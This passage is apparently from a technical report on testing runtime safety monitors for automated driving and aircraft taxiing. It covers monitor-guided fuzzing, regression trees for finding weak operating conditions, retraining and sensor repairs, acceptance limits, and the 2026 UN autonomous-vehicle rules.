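A third run can show whether a warning would have helped. The tester knows from the silent run when the violation happens, so they can trigger the intervention 3 seconds before it, regardless of what the monitor forecasts. If the car still crashes, an alarm at that moment could not have prevented the crash with that intervention, and the tester can report the case separately.

However, a monitor can't necessarily foresee every preventable crash. In one of AV-Fuzzer's crashes, Apollo was following a vehicle that ran into a stationary one and stopped dead. Apollo began to brake 7.3 metres away at 41 kilometres an hour, when it needed at least 8.75 metres to stop. At that speed a car covers 34 metres in 3 seconds, so an alarm 3 seconds earlier would have left plenty of room. But the vehicle in front may still have been driving normally then, and only a monitor with information about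 the stationary vehicle could have predicted the crash. The tester should check whether the monitor's inputs contained any sign of the danger before asking the developer to repair the monitor.

### Using monitors to guide or judge a fuzzer

Monitors can also help to fuzz the driving software, most simply as an oracle. In *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues (2018) describe ASTAA, a program that intercepts messages between the parts of a running robot and replaces selected values. For example, it might set every speed command to an invalid number for two seconds and leave all other messages unchanged. Because the rest of the system keeps running, the robot still responds to its surroundings, and the test can expose faults that a single bad command would not.

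Runtime monitors then check safety rules, for example that the robot must not move while its emergency stop is engaged. Over five years, Hutchison and colleagues tested 17 systems and found hundreds of bugs, including one that let an unmanned ground vehicle exceed its speed limit. They expected that looking only for software crashes would miss important failures, and the later study by Zizyte and colleagues supports this.

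These monitors make good oracles because they check simple rules against what has already happened. A forecasting monitor would be a poor replacement, because each of its false alarms would count as a failure of the driving software.

Forecasts are more useful for deciding where to search. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2025) presents Foresee, which starts from a simulated drive without a failure. Foresee looks for vehicles and pedestrians that came near the car or crossed its path. For those that did not cross its path, it varies the car's speed and rate of turn slightly and checks whether the new path would have passed close to them. It ranks these near misses by risk, cuts out 6 or 10 seconds of the drive around each of the riskiest, and runs altered versions of each clip. Each alteration either replaces the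 nearest vehicle with another model or gives that vehicle a random steering angle.

Naziri and colleagues tested two driving systems in CARLA, InterFuser and TransFuser. To compare guides, they replaced Foresee's forecasts with random choice or with SelfOracle, the autoencoder monitor described earlier. For InterFuser they also searched around every second of every drive. These are the average numbers of collisions over three repetitions, with 10-second clips and, except in the exhaustive search, up to four clips per drive:

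| How the program chose the clips | InterFuser | TransFuser |
|---|---|---|
| Foresee's forecasts | 93.7 | 28.3 |
| SelfOracle | 65.0 | 23.3 |
| Random choice | 32.7 | 20.7 |
| Every second of the drive | 233.3 | Not run |

Across both systems, Foresee found 129% more collisions than random choice and 38% more than SelfOracle. Most of the gain came from InterFuser. For TransFuser, Naziri and colleagues describe Foresee's advantage over random choice in this setting as very small. In InterFuser's drives, Foresee found only about 40% of the collisions that the exhaustive search found, but it found 14.6 an hour, compared with 3.5 for the exhaustive search.

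In another experiment, DriveFuzz searched each drive first, and Foresee then searched the drives in which DriveFuzz had found no failure. After two rounds with InterFuser, DriveFuzz had found 33 failures and Foresee another 31, an increase of 94%. With TransFuser the numbers were 37 and 17, an increase of 46%. This is good evidence that near misses remain after a DriveFuzz search. It doesn't show that Foresee was the best use of the extra time, because DriveFuzz did not run alone for the same extra time.

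Many of Foresee's collisions may also have been unavoidable. Naziri and colleagues describe its alterations as small, but the random steering angle can range from full left to full right, and they don't report checking who was at fault. In tests on four further maps, 181 of the 291 collisions were sideways collisions with other vehicles, as one would expect if nearby vehicles sometimes swerved into the car. Failures in Apollo, which they tested separately, would be more useful for testing a monitor. When another vehicle encroached on its lane, Apollo swerved and began to weave, and in some runs the weaving grew until the car left the lane and hit a wall or a pole. A lane-position forecaster should be able to predict these departures.

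Foresee's method would need longer clips to test a runtime monitor. Its 10-second clips begin only 5 seconds before the near miss, but the forecasting monitor in the taxiing tests used 9 seconds of history and forecast 3 seconds ahead. A clip would have to start at least 12 seconds before the near miss to give that monitor enough data before it is judged. Foresee's 10-second clips took about 30 seconds to run, so somewhat longer ones should still take less time than DriveFuzz's full drives.

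The comparison with SelfOracle shows that a runtime monitor can guide a fuzzer, but a monitor's ratings must not determine which scenarios it is tested on. Suppose a set of drives contains 100 near misses, all of which lead to a crash when altered. The monitor rates 60 as high risk and 40 as low risk. A search guided by these ratings alters only the 60, finds 60 crashes and records an alarm before each. The monitor appears to predict every crash, although it would miss 40 of the 100.

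The score *s* avoids this problem even though it includes the monitor's forecasts, because it rewards low forecasts on drives that the simulator shows to be dangerous. A guide that uses only the simulator's true distances, such as AV-Fuzzer's safety potential, also avoids it. Naziri and colleagues plan to try guides that forecast several quantities over several time steps, much as the forecasting monitor does. Using a second forecaster as the guide is riskier, because it and the monitor might miss the same dangers if a developer trained both on the same drives. Some runs should therefore use randomly chosen scenarios, which can reveal crashes that neither forecaster predicts.

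## Finding the operating conditions in which the monitor is weak

Fuzz testing produces individual failures, such as a lost alarm on a wet bend. A developer also needs to know whether the failures are concentrated in a few operating conditions, which an average over all the test drives can hide. If 2% of the drives take place in freezing fog, the monitor could fail on every one of them and still succeed on 98% of all drives.

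### How a regression tree finds a weak context

A regression tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to sort drives into groups with similar scores. Sharifi and colleagues suggest it for finding contexts in which the monitor is weak because an engineer can read the result as a list of rules.

The engineer starts with a table that has one row per drive, or scenario. The features are the columns that the tree can ask about, in this case the context parameters, such as the height of the sun and the state of the road. The target is the column that the tree has to predict, in this case the monitor's score on that drive. Here are eight invented drives by the lane-keeping car, scored by F3, which gives recall more weight than precision:

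| Sun | Road | F3 on each of two drives | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Dry | 0.99, 0.97 | 0.98 |
| High | Wet | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Low | Dry | 0.97, 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Low | Wet | 0.81, 0.79 | 0.80 |

The program tries every way of splitting the rows into two groups, *A* and *B*, with one question about one feature. It keeps the split with the smallest squared error:

$$\sum_{i\in A}(s_i-\bar{s}_A)^2+\sum_{i\in B}(s_i-\bar{s}_B)^2$$

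where $s_i$ is the score of drive *i* and $\bar{s}_A$ and $\bar{s}_B$ are the group averages. Splitting by the sun leaves an error of 0.0262 and splitting by the road leaves 0.0334, so the first question is about the sun. The program then repeats the search within each group. The four drives in high sun hardly differ, but a question about the road divides the four in low sun into pairs that average 0.96 and 0.80. Each final group is a leaf, and the answers that lead to it form a rule: if the sun is low and the road is wet, the expected F3 is 0.80.

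With enough questions, the tree would put every drive in its own leaf and merely reproduce the table. The engineer therefore limits the number of successive questions and sets a minimum number of drives per leaf. Ten-fold cross-validation is one way to choose these limits. For each candidate pair of limits, the program divides the rows into ten parts, builds a tree from nine and measures its error on the tenth, then repeats this until it has tested on every part. The engineer keeps the limits with the lowest average error.

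R² is the share of the variation in the scores that the tree explains. In the example, the squared error is 0.0462 before any split and 0.0006 with three leaves, so R² is 0.99. R² is usually much lower on real data.

### The demonstration on the taxiing aircraft

Sharifi and colleagues tried the method on the requirement that the taxiing aircraft stay within 5 metres of the centreline. The features were the time of day, the cloud cover, and the aircraft's starting distance and heading angle from the centreline. The target was the F3 score of the Temporal Fusion Transformer at the 0.995 quantile. The tree with the lowest cross-validation error had a mean squared error of 0.0003 and an R² of 0.68. They report the three rules with the lowest scores, which appear below with the score for the whole test set. The last two columns show the precision that would give each score if the monitor missed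 no violations, and the recall that would give it if the monitor raised no false alarms.

| Context | F3 | Precision, if no violation is missed | Recall, if there are no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon, moderate or high cloud | 0.952 | 0.67 | 0.947 |
| Afternoon, little or no cloud | 0.973 | 0.78 | 0.970 |
| Morning, starting heading between −10 and −7.5 degrees | 0.984 | 0.86 | 0.982 |
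| Whole test set | 0.992 | 0.93 | 0.991 |

A run can therefore score 0.952 because one alarm in three is false, which is a nuisance, or because the monitor misses one violation in 19, which is dangerous. False alarms far outnumbered missed violations in the whole test set, so the monitor probably warns too readily on cloudy afternoons. This is not certain, because a single miss can greatly lower the score of a run that contains few violations. Sharifi and colleagues advise users to be vigilant in the contexts where the monitor is weak and to intervene if necessary, but extra vigilance does little good if the problem there is false alarms.

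F3 also depends on how often violations occur. Suppose a monitor catches every violation and raises a false alarm in 5% of quiet windows. Its F3 is 0.995 where half of the windows contain a violation and 0.913 where 5% do. A tree would pick out the second context as weak, even though the monitor's miss and false alarm rates are the same in both. Sharifi and colleagues do not report how common violations were under each rule, so the afternoon runs may simply have contained fewer violations. Almost half of all the runs also had no violation in the part used for testing, which leaves recall undefined. A developer can avoid these problems by fitting one tree to the share of violations missed and another to the share of quiet windows with a false alarm.

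The third rule is the least convincing. Its score is only 0.008 below the overall figure, while the tree's typical error on a single run is about 0.017 (the square root of 0.0003). The difference could still be real if many runs support it, but Sharifi and colleagues do not give the number of runs in each leaf. The timing is also odd. Runs lasted 200 seconds on average and the test windows came from the last fifth of each, so the rule links the aircraft's heading at the start to the monitor's accuracy more than two and a half minutes later. A bad start may have made the aircraft settle on the wrong line and stay there, or the link may be a coincidence.

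The forecaster had also trained on the first four-fifths of the same runs. The scores therefore measure how well it continued drives it had partly trained on, and it could be weak in different contexts on entirely new drives. Sharifi and colleagues present the tree as a feasibility check and report one only for this requirement, with none for the lane-keeping car.

### Accuracy is not consistency

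In the thesis, Sharifi presents the tree mainly as a way to assess a monitor's explainability, and also suggests that it gives insight into robustness. However, the tree compares accuracy on clean inputs from different drives, so it does not measure consistency.

A monitor can be accurate without being consistent, or consistent without being accurate, because accuracy depends on whether its highest forecast is on the correct side of zero, and consistency depends on how far from zero that forecast is. Suppose that in fog the monitor warns of every violation and never raises a false alarm, but its highest forecasts before a violation are only about +0.03 m. Its F3 is perfect, but a GPS error that lowers each forecast by 0.05 m cancels every alarm. On gravel roads, the same monitor raises many false alarms with forecasts of about +0.60 m. Its F3 is poor, but the same GPS error cancels none of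 those alarms. A developer who fitted a tree to F3 would therefore investigate the gravel roads and miss the loss of alarms in fog.

The two kinds of weakness may often coincide, for example where the monitor had little training data, but F3 alone cannot show whether they do.

### A tree for lost alarms

To find contexts where the monitor is inconsistent, a tester can keep the method and change the target to the lost-alarm rate. No published study appears to have done this, so the following numbers are invented. A test perturbs 1,000 windows in which the monitor raised an alarm:

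| Context | Alarm windows | Lost alarms | Lost-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun and wet road | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| All other contexts | 900 | 15 | 1.7% |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

Low sun on a wet road accounts for a tenth of the alarms but almost two-thirds of the losses, so the overall rate of 4% is much too low for those conditions and too high for the rest. To build the tree, the tester gives each window a target of 1 if its alarm was lost and 0 if not, so the average target in a leaf is that leaf's lost-alarm rate.

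R² would be only 0.13 for this tree, although its rule is far more useful than any of the three for the aircraft. R² is low because most alarms are not lost even in the weak context, and the tree cannot predict which ones will be. The R² of 0.68 came from predicting the score of a whole run, which averages over many windows and so varies less by chance. The difference between the leaves of the lost-alarm tree is a better measure of its usefulness than R².

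If the windows are independent, that difference is statistically clear, with 95% confidence intervals of about 18% to 34% for the weak context and 1% to 2.7% for the rest. But if the 100 windows came from only four drives, and windows from the same drive had a correlation of 0.5, the correction given earlier would make them equivalent to about eight independent windows. One unusual drive could then have supplied all 25 lost alarms. It is safer to use a table with one row per drive, where the target is the drive's lost-alarm rate and the weight is its number of alarm windows.

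The choice of perturbations affects how to interpret the tree. If the tester applies the same errors in every context, the leaves differ because the monitor is more sensitive in some contexts than in others, which makes the tree more useful for repairing the monitor. If the errors come from field logs, they may be larger between tall buildings than on open roads, so the tree reflects both the monitor's sensitivity and the quality of the GPS signal. This tree is more useful for estimating risk on the road.

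### Readable rules for unreliable perception

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), introduced earlier, also learns rules about operating conditions, but its rules concern the monitored component, an object detector. It describes a monitor that predicts from the conditions whether the detector is likely to miss something. It uses fuzzy logic, in which an image can belong partly to a group.

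The monitor learns from one image at a time. It places each image in the nearest existing group or, if none is close enough, starts a new one. Every group has a prototype, which is the average of the conditions of its members. An image with conditions *o* belongs to group *k*, with prototype $p_k$ and spread $\sigma_k$, to the degree

$$\mu_k(o)=\frac{1}{1+\lVert o-p_k\rVert^2/\sigma_k^2}$$

An image identical to the prototype has a membership of 1, and one at a distance of three spreads has a membership of 0.1. Each group provides one rule, which applies to conditions that resemble its prototype, so an engineer can see what the rule covers by looking at a typical image. The prediction is harder to interpret because it is a weighted sum of all the conditions.

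The data came from BDD100K, a collection of real driving images labeled by weather, type of scene and time of day. The program added measures of brightness, contrast, clearness and blur. Removing images with undefined labels left 6,127 for training and 2,626 for validation. The monitor formed ten groups of images and linked two of them to unreliable detection: dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights, and certain images of city streets on overcast days. The paper then uses the groups to write a readable specification of the operational design domain that excludes those two.

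As a runtime monitor it did poorly. The paper reports safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost per image, which convert into these shares:

| Monitor | Detector errors caught | Correct images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 51% | 39% |
| Naive Bayes, a simple probability model | 39% | 40% |
| Decision tree | 47% | 35% |
| Neural network | 7% | 9% |
| Fuzzy rules | 4% | 2% |

The fuzzy monitor rarely interrupts the detector needlessly because it rarely raises an alarm. A second comparison counted only missed cars that could lead to a collision with a stopped vehicle ahead. The fuzzy monitor caught none of these misses, while the neural network caught 85% but raised needless alarms on 77% of all images. Such misses occurred on only about 0.5% of the images, or roughly a dozen, so the ranking in this comparison is very uncertain.

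According to the abstract, the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than the other monitors did, but it had the lowest safety gain in both comparisons. The paper attributes this to the specification, which had already excluded the bad conditions and so left little to gain. This is hard to accept for the first comparison, in which the detector still made errors on about 41% of the images. The comparison is also flawed, because safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the published sums range from 0.396 to 0.475. The monitors were probably not all tested on the same images.

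None of the five monitors was much better than chance at recognising individual errors from the conditions, which is a good reason not to use rules based on those conditions as the only safeguard on the road. The conditions can still be useful for finding weak contexts, since a context can double the error rate while leaving most individual errors unpredictable.

A single fuzzy group can describe a weak context in which images are rather dark, rather unclear and low in contrast, whereas a tree needs several sharp limits to do so. The disadvantage is that a prototype has no sharp limits to check. For example, the exclusion for clear nights gives a single brightness value, 18.167, but not how close to it an image has to be. The paper acknowledges that one prototype may represent its group badly, that poor labels lead to poor rules, and that reviewing many groups would take people a long time.

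### Monitors that learn where the vehicle is safe

The tree describes each drive by conditions that stay fixed, so it cannot show the effect of their order or duration, but learned monitors of the operational design domain can. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) explains how to build one for TaxiNet, the Boeing network of which TinyTaxiNet is a smaller, open-source counterpart. In its example, a small patch of skid marks on the runway may briefly disturb the position estimate before the aircraft recovers, but a long stretch can cause a series of errors that takes the aircraft off the runway. A tree given only the total amount of skid marks would treat ten short patches the same as one long patch with the same total.

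Their software, VerifAI, simulates many runs and cuts each into short, overlapping sequences of observations. It labels each sequence by whether the aircraft breaks a requirement in the next few steps, and a learning algorithm then looks for patterns that precede these failures. Because the observations have to be available and reliable on a real aircraft, Torfah and colleagues suggest using the weather and the time of day but perhaps not the camera image or the network's own output.

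Labelling can also reveal gaps in the data. If two sequences have identical observations but different outcomes, the program has to resolve the conflict before learning. These conflicts are useful to someone analysing a monitor because they mean that chance or an unrecorded condition caused the different outcomes.

Torfah and Seshia (2022), in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, developed the approach further and evaluated it on an autonomous driving case study. Their monitor predicts from a sequence of observations whether the vehicle is about to leave its operational design domain, which they define as the conditions in which using the learned components does not endanger the system. When a test finds a counterexample, a case that the monitor judges wrongly, they feed it back into the learning process to improve the monitor. This concentrates effort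 near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, where an evenly spread sample may have few runs.

These methods learn when the vehicle is in danger, whereas the tree learns when the safety monitor is wrong. An icy bend may be outside the operational design domain even though the monitor predicts every skid on it. A developer could instead train the same kind of sequence learner on lost alarms to find out, for example, whether alarms disappear mainly in the seconds after a car leaves a tunnel, but the result might be much harder to read than a tree.

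Both approaches also depend on someone naming the right conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* points out that engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating domain. Some methods therefore define the domain by the ranges and distributions of the data. This can cover conditions nobody has named, but it makes the rules harder to explain.

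### Explaining a single forecast

A tree can show that the monitor loses alarms in low sun on wet roads, but not which inputs the monitor relied on. Feature attribution addresses this by dividing one output of a model among its inputs. Shapley values, a common method, measure how much the output changes when each input is added, averaged over every order of adding them.

Suppose a forecast for the lane-keeping car is −0.60 with typical inputs. Replacing only the GPS history with the actual one, which shows a drift, raises the forecast to −0.10. Replacing only the weather label with "wet" raises it to −0.50. With both replaced, the forecast is +0.10 and the monitor raises an alarm. The GPS history adds 0.50 if it is replaced first and 0.60 if it is replaced second, so its share is the average, 0.55. The weather label adds 0.10 or 0.20, so its share is 0.15. The two shares add up to the whole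 rise of 0.70.

Here the label's share is larger than the margin above zero, which suggests that a wrong label could cancel the alarm. Setting the label to "dry" confirms this by returning the forecast to −0.10. If the label has a large share in most alarms in a weak context, the tester knows to perturb it first.

An attribution explains why the forecast is high but doesn't show whether it is correct. It also depends on what the tester counts as typical inputs, and it may require forecasts for combinations of inputs that rarely occur. A related method, LIME, fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complex one around a single input. The 2025 fuzzy-logic paper criticises LIME because somebody has to choose the interesting cases and fit a new model for each. A tree can help with that choice by narrowing thousands of windows to the few hundred in a weak leaf.

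*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) reviews explanation methods for driving and describes several purposes for them, including helping developers find and repair malfunctions and helping users adjust their trust to what the vehicle can do. A rule about cloudy afternoons might serve both groups. Attributions mainly help developers, since a passenger can do little with the information that a GPS history contributed 0.55.

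### How the rules can mislead

A tree can split only on conditions in its table. The table for the taxiing aircraft had no column for rain or skid marks, both of which Torfah and colleagues mention as possible influences on the same task. If a missing condition is correlated with a recorded one, the tree may attribute the missing condition's effect to the recorded one. In an example simulation program from Torfah and colleagues, it rains in a third of the runs, and only under three of the six cloud types. Those three types occur in two-thirds of the runs, so it rains in half of those runs. Suppose a monitor scores 0.90 in rain and 0.99 otherwise. Without a column for rain, the tree would show a score of 0.945 for those cloud types and 0.99 for the others, even though the clouds themselves don't affect the score.

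Recording both conditions may not be enough if they nearly always occur together. When low sun coincides with the evening rush hour, the tree uses whichever condition gives a slightly smaller error, and the other may never appear in a rule. A simple check is to remove the chosen feature and fit the tree again. If the new tree is almost as good, the data cannot separate the effects of the two conditions. Recorded road drives do not follow a sampling design. The aircraft data were better in this respect, because Sharifi and colleagues chose the 1,996 scenarios by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the values of each parameter evenly over its range.

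A context missing from the test drives cannot appear in the rules. For an autonomous taxi in Ottawa, Sharifi recommends that the test drives include freezing rain and blizzards on rural roads without visible markings. If no test drive contains a blizzard, a tree may put blizzards in the same leaf as ordinary winter weather and give them that leaf's good score.

Small leaves give unreliable rates, and the leaf with the highest rate is especially likely to look worse than it is. If 20 leaves each held 50 independent alarm windows and all had a true lost-alarm rate of 4%, the chance that at least one showed a rate of 10% or more would be 63%. The problem is worse in practice because the program searches for splits that make the leaves differ.

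Trees are also unstable. In the table of eight drives, changing one of the two scores for high sun and a wet road from 0.98 to 0.86 makes the tree split first on the road instead of the sun. Low sun on a wet road is still a leaf with the same score of 0.80, so the tester should compare the trees' rules rather than their shapes. One way is to fit a tree to each of a few hundred bootstrap samples of the drives and count how often each rule appears. A rule that appears in 90% of the trees deserves more attention than one that appears in 20%.

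Even a stable rule describes when the monitor is weak but doesn't explain why. Afternoon cloud may have made the runway markings hard to see, shadows at that time may have resembled a centreline, or the aircraft may have behaved in a way that is rare in the training data. The rule is compatible with all three explanations, and each calls for a different repair.

### Confirming a rule and using it to guide fuzzing

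Because the drives that produced a rule cannot also confirm it, the tester has to write the rule down, decide what result would confirm it, and then run new drives. In the lost-alarm example, the tester might simulate 60 drives in low sun on wet roads, take one alarm window from each, and require at least seven lost alarms. If the true rate in these conditions were 4%, like the overall rate, the chance of seven or more would be about 1%. If it were 25%, the chance of fewer than seven would be below 1%. The new rate may well be lower than 25%, because the tree selected this context for its high rate, but even 15% would be a serious weakness.

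To find out which condition matters, the tester can simulate more drives on the same routes, with high and low sun on both dry and wet roads, and keep everything else the same. If alarms disappear only when low sun and a wet road occur together, the cause probably involves both, such as glare from the surface. If they disappear on wet roads whether the sun is high or low, the sun's height doesn't matter. Changing the road surface also changes how the car drives and how much danger it is in, but the comparison is still valid because the test measures each lost alarm against the clean forecast for the same window. The tester needs enough alarm windows in all four groups, and a dry road in high sun may produce few.

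Sharifi and colleagues propose using the rules to choose new training scenarios and plan to study the effect. The rules can also supply seeds for fuzzing. In the weak context, 75 of the 100 alarms survived the original perturbations, and a guided search can test how many of these also survive a worse combination of perturbations within realistic limits. For closed-loop tests, the fuzzer can start from low sun and a wet road and vary the traffic, speed and bends.

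A reasonable plan is to spread half of the fuzzer's budget evenly over all true alarms and use the other half in the weak contexts. The other contexts still need testing because they contain 885 surviving alarms, and a rare combination of faults that did not appear in the first test could cancel some of them.

The tester can then use the results of the even half to fit a new tree that predicts whether the search cancelled the alarm. Its rules describe where alarms are fragile under the worst realistic disturbance. The tester should leave out the half that concentrated on the weak contexts, because a longer search alone makes alarms look more fragile.

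## Repairing the monitor and deciding whether to deploy it

If a monitor misses alarms in low sun on wet roads, its developer can retrain it on more drives in those conditions, train it on deliberately degraded inputs, set it to raise alarms more readily, add a sensor, or keep the car out of those conditions. The best choice depends on why the monitor misses the alarms, and the developer has to test it again after every repair.

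### Retraining on weak contexts

Sharifi suggests generating more training scenarios in the contexts where the monitor is weak, but has not yet tested whether this helps. The weaker results for the aircraft's heading and for the car give some reason to expect that it would, since Sharifi concludes from them that the training data need many varied violations. Adding a thousand uneventful drives on wet roads would therefore be a poor repair, because they contain no examples of how a departure from the lane begins.

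MLCSHE, the thesis's search program for dangerous combinations of scenario and component output, could supply better examples. Sharifi proposes training monitors on the combinations it finds near the boundary between safe and unsafe driving. But the program generates the component's outputs itself, so some combinations may include errors that the real component never makes.

The main drawback of retraining is the computing time. Sharifi's monitoring experiments took more than 7,500 hours on graphics processors, spread over 42 days. Retraining one network would take far less, but the developer also has to simulate the new drives and repeat the tests. Retraining can make the monitor worse in other contexts, because the same weights produce all its forecasts. It also can't supply information that is missing from the inputs. If the GPS reading is half a second late and the inputs don't reveal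 the delay, more examples will at best make the network more cautious.

### Training on degraded data

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, build degradation into the training from the start. Their monitor estimates from a camera image whether conditions are too poor for a neural network that reads speed signs. They started with 4,110 small photographs of German signs, on which the network was 98% accurate, and added haze and blur. For haze, they blended each pixel *x* with a haze colour *c*:

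$$x'=(1-\varepsilon)x+\varepsilon c$$

where ε is the strength of the haze, from 0 to 1. Five strengths of haze and five of blur gave 25 versions of every photograph, or 102,750 images. After inspecting the first results, they reduced the maximum strengths to avoid unrealistic images.

They then measured the sign reader's accuracy on each of the 25 sets and used it to give every image in the set the same label. The car could drive normally at 70% or more (15 sets), had to limit its speed between 40% and 70% (seven sets), and had to stop or hand over to a person below 40% (three sets). A second neural network, trained to predict these labels from the images, got 92% right, compared with 60% for a monitor that always predicted "drive normally".

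The 92% figure is probably too high. Vardal and colleagues shuffled the degraded images before splitting them into training and test sets, so almost every test image had near copies of itself in the training set. Both sets also contained the same 25 combinations of haze and blur. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the monitor would work on new photographs, intermediate strengths of haze and blur, or other kinds of degradation. A stricter test would keep all versions of a photograph in the same set and reserve some combinations for testing.

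Another weakness of the labels is that they describe a whole set of images rather than individual signs. The sign reader could misread three signs in ten while the monitor correctly reported that the car could drive normally. Vardal and colleagues chose the thresholds as an example and warn that different ones could lead to more missed risks or more false warnings. Their experiment shows that the method is feasible, but it doesn't compare a monitor before and after repair.

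An engineer could retrain the forecasting monitor by adding GPS errors and delays from field logs to the training windows and keeping the true future metric as the target. The network would then learn to forecast the car's real position from imperfect readings. Its forecasts would probably become less certain, which would raise the upper quantile and cause more false alarms. Accuracy on clean inputs may also fall, as it did when Zhou and colleagues retrained their artificial-pancreas monitors to follow medical safety rules. The training would protect mainly against the kinds of error the engineer included.

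### Changing the threshold, the sensors or the operating conditions

A more cautious alarm threshold is the quickest repair because it needs no retraining, but it adds false alarms, as the results for higher quantiles showed. The developer can limit these by using the higher quantile only in the context where the monitor performs poorly. This works only if the car identifies that context correctly. If the monitor performs poorly on wet roads, for example, labelling a wet road "dry" would switch off the extra caution.

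If the monitor raises spurious alarms, the developer might require several in a row before the car reacts. Vardal and colleagues suggest this for systems that process a continuous stream of images. But with one forecast a second, waiting for three alarms uses up two seconds of a three-second warning.

A redundant sensor is a better repair when the monitor fails because a reading is wrong or missing. If two sensors each fail in 1% of windows, independently of each other, they fail together in only 0.01%. Two GPS receivers would fail together far more often because a tunnel blocks both. A lidar that measures the distance to the kerb has different weaknesses, so it would be a more useful second source. But it costs more, and the monitor may need retraining to use it.

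When two sensors disagree, the monitor can't determine which is wrong. Using the reading that places the car closer to its limit prevents many missed alarms but adds false ones. A third sensor allows a majority vote but costs more.

The developer can also exclude the weak context from the operational design domain. Excluding low sun on wet roads would affect few trips in a dry city, but a taxi service in a rainy one might lose many of its morning and evening trips. The car still has to recognise the excluded conditions, and rain can begin during a journey. The car then has to stop safely or hand over to a person, and it depends on the monitor in the weak context until it does. Exclusion therefore reduces the time the car spends in that context, but the lost-alarm rate there still has to be tolerable.

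### Why a repaired monitor needs new test drives

Suppose a test found 40 lost alarms in 1,000, and the retrained monitor keeps all 40 when the tester applies the same perturbations to the same windows. If those windows were in the new training data, the network may have memorized them and still be just as fragile on similar ones. The retrained monitor may also lose some of the 960 alarms that survived the first test. If the rerun instead uses new random noise, some of the 40 alarms will survive by chance even without a repair.

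A fair comparison uses drives that were not used to find the weakness or train the repair. The tester runs the old and new monitors on the same windows from these drives, with the same disturbances, and includes enough drives from outside the weak context to detect whether the new monitor performs worse there. The original failures are still worth rerunning, because if an alarm disappears again, the repair did not work for that case. If the developer chose a new threshold by looking at the old test results, it also has to be tested on new drives.

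Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. Suppose a monitor that is too fragile has a 5% chance of passing the test. If a team builds ten equally fragile versions and tests each on its own set of new drives, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. The team should report how many versions it tested and confirm the passing version on another set of new drives.

### Setting the acceptance limits

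The tolerable lost-alarm rate depends on how often dangerous situations arise and how many of them the monitor must catch. Suppose the lane-keeping car would leave its lane once in every 1,000 hours without a monitor, and the developer tolerates one departure without a timely alarm in every 100,000 hours. The monitor may then miss 1% of the departures:

$$\frac{1/100{,}000}{1/1{,}000}=0.01$$

This 1% has to cover the violations that the monitor misses on clean inputs as well as the alarms it loses through disturbances. If it misses 0.5% on clean inputs, and disturbances like those in the test accompany one dangerous situation in ten, the highest tolerable lost-alarm rate *L* follows from

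$$0.005+0.995\times0.1\times L=0.01$$

which gives *L* ≈ 5%. If rain causes both skidding and bad readings, disturbances might accompany half of the dangerous situations, and the limit falls to about 1%. A developer who measures how common disturbances are in ordinary driving can therefore set the limit far too high.

With these figures, the published car results would be unacceptable even without perturbations, because the best forecaster missed about 1.5% of violations at its most cautious quantile, more than the whole allowance.

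The developer should compare the limit with the upper end of the confidence interval. By the formula given earlier, showing with 95% confidence that the lost-alarm rate is below 5% takes 59 independent true alarms, none of which disappears in the test. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299. Showing with the same confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 0.5% of violations on clean inputs takes 598 independent violations without a miss.

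The results of a guided search need a different limit, because the number of failures it finds is not a failure rate. For example, the developer might require that no combination of faults that appears in more than one in 10,000 logged windows can cancel a true alarm.

A monitor's success rate depends on the driving software it watches, so a calculation like the one above holds only for the version of the software that supplied its figures. For this reason, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call it an illusory solution to multiply the rate of dangerous situations by the share that the monitor fails to prevent. They explain that the method is tempting because testing the two separately takes much less driving than measuring the accident rate directly, and because the result seems to remain valid when the driving software changes.

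The 1% also has to cover alarms that come in time but don't prevent the departure, for example because the brakes can't hold the car on ice, so fewer alarms can be lost. Schnitzer and colleagues warn more generally that a fixed threshold for one component can create false confidence in the whole system. They want safety, AI and domain experts to judge the evidence together and record their reasons.

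Needless stops need a separate limit, because a developer can reduce lost alarms by making the monitor more cautious. Suppose the developer allows one needless stop in 100 hours. At one forecast a second, this is one in 360,000 forecasts. The 1% spurious-alarm rate in the earlier example would cause up to 3,600 stops in that time if every alarm stopped the car.

A needless stop can also lead to a rear-end collision, which Terrosi and colleagues describe as frequent in road tests of some autonomous vehicles. If one needless stop in 1,000 led to a collision, a car that stopped needlessly once every 100 hours would have one such collision every 100,000 hours. This is the same as the rate of departures without a timely alarm that the developer had agreed to tolerate.

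### What the rules require

The new United Nations rules leave most of these numbers to the manufacturer. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts under different international agreements, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notification dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries that belong to its agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same date.

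Manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system throughout the life of the automated driving system and prove that their test environments are credible (UN News, 2026). They will also have to submit a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sidley, 2026), a law firm's account of the draft global regulation, describes the safety case as central to the regulation and adds that authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

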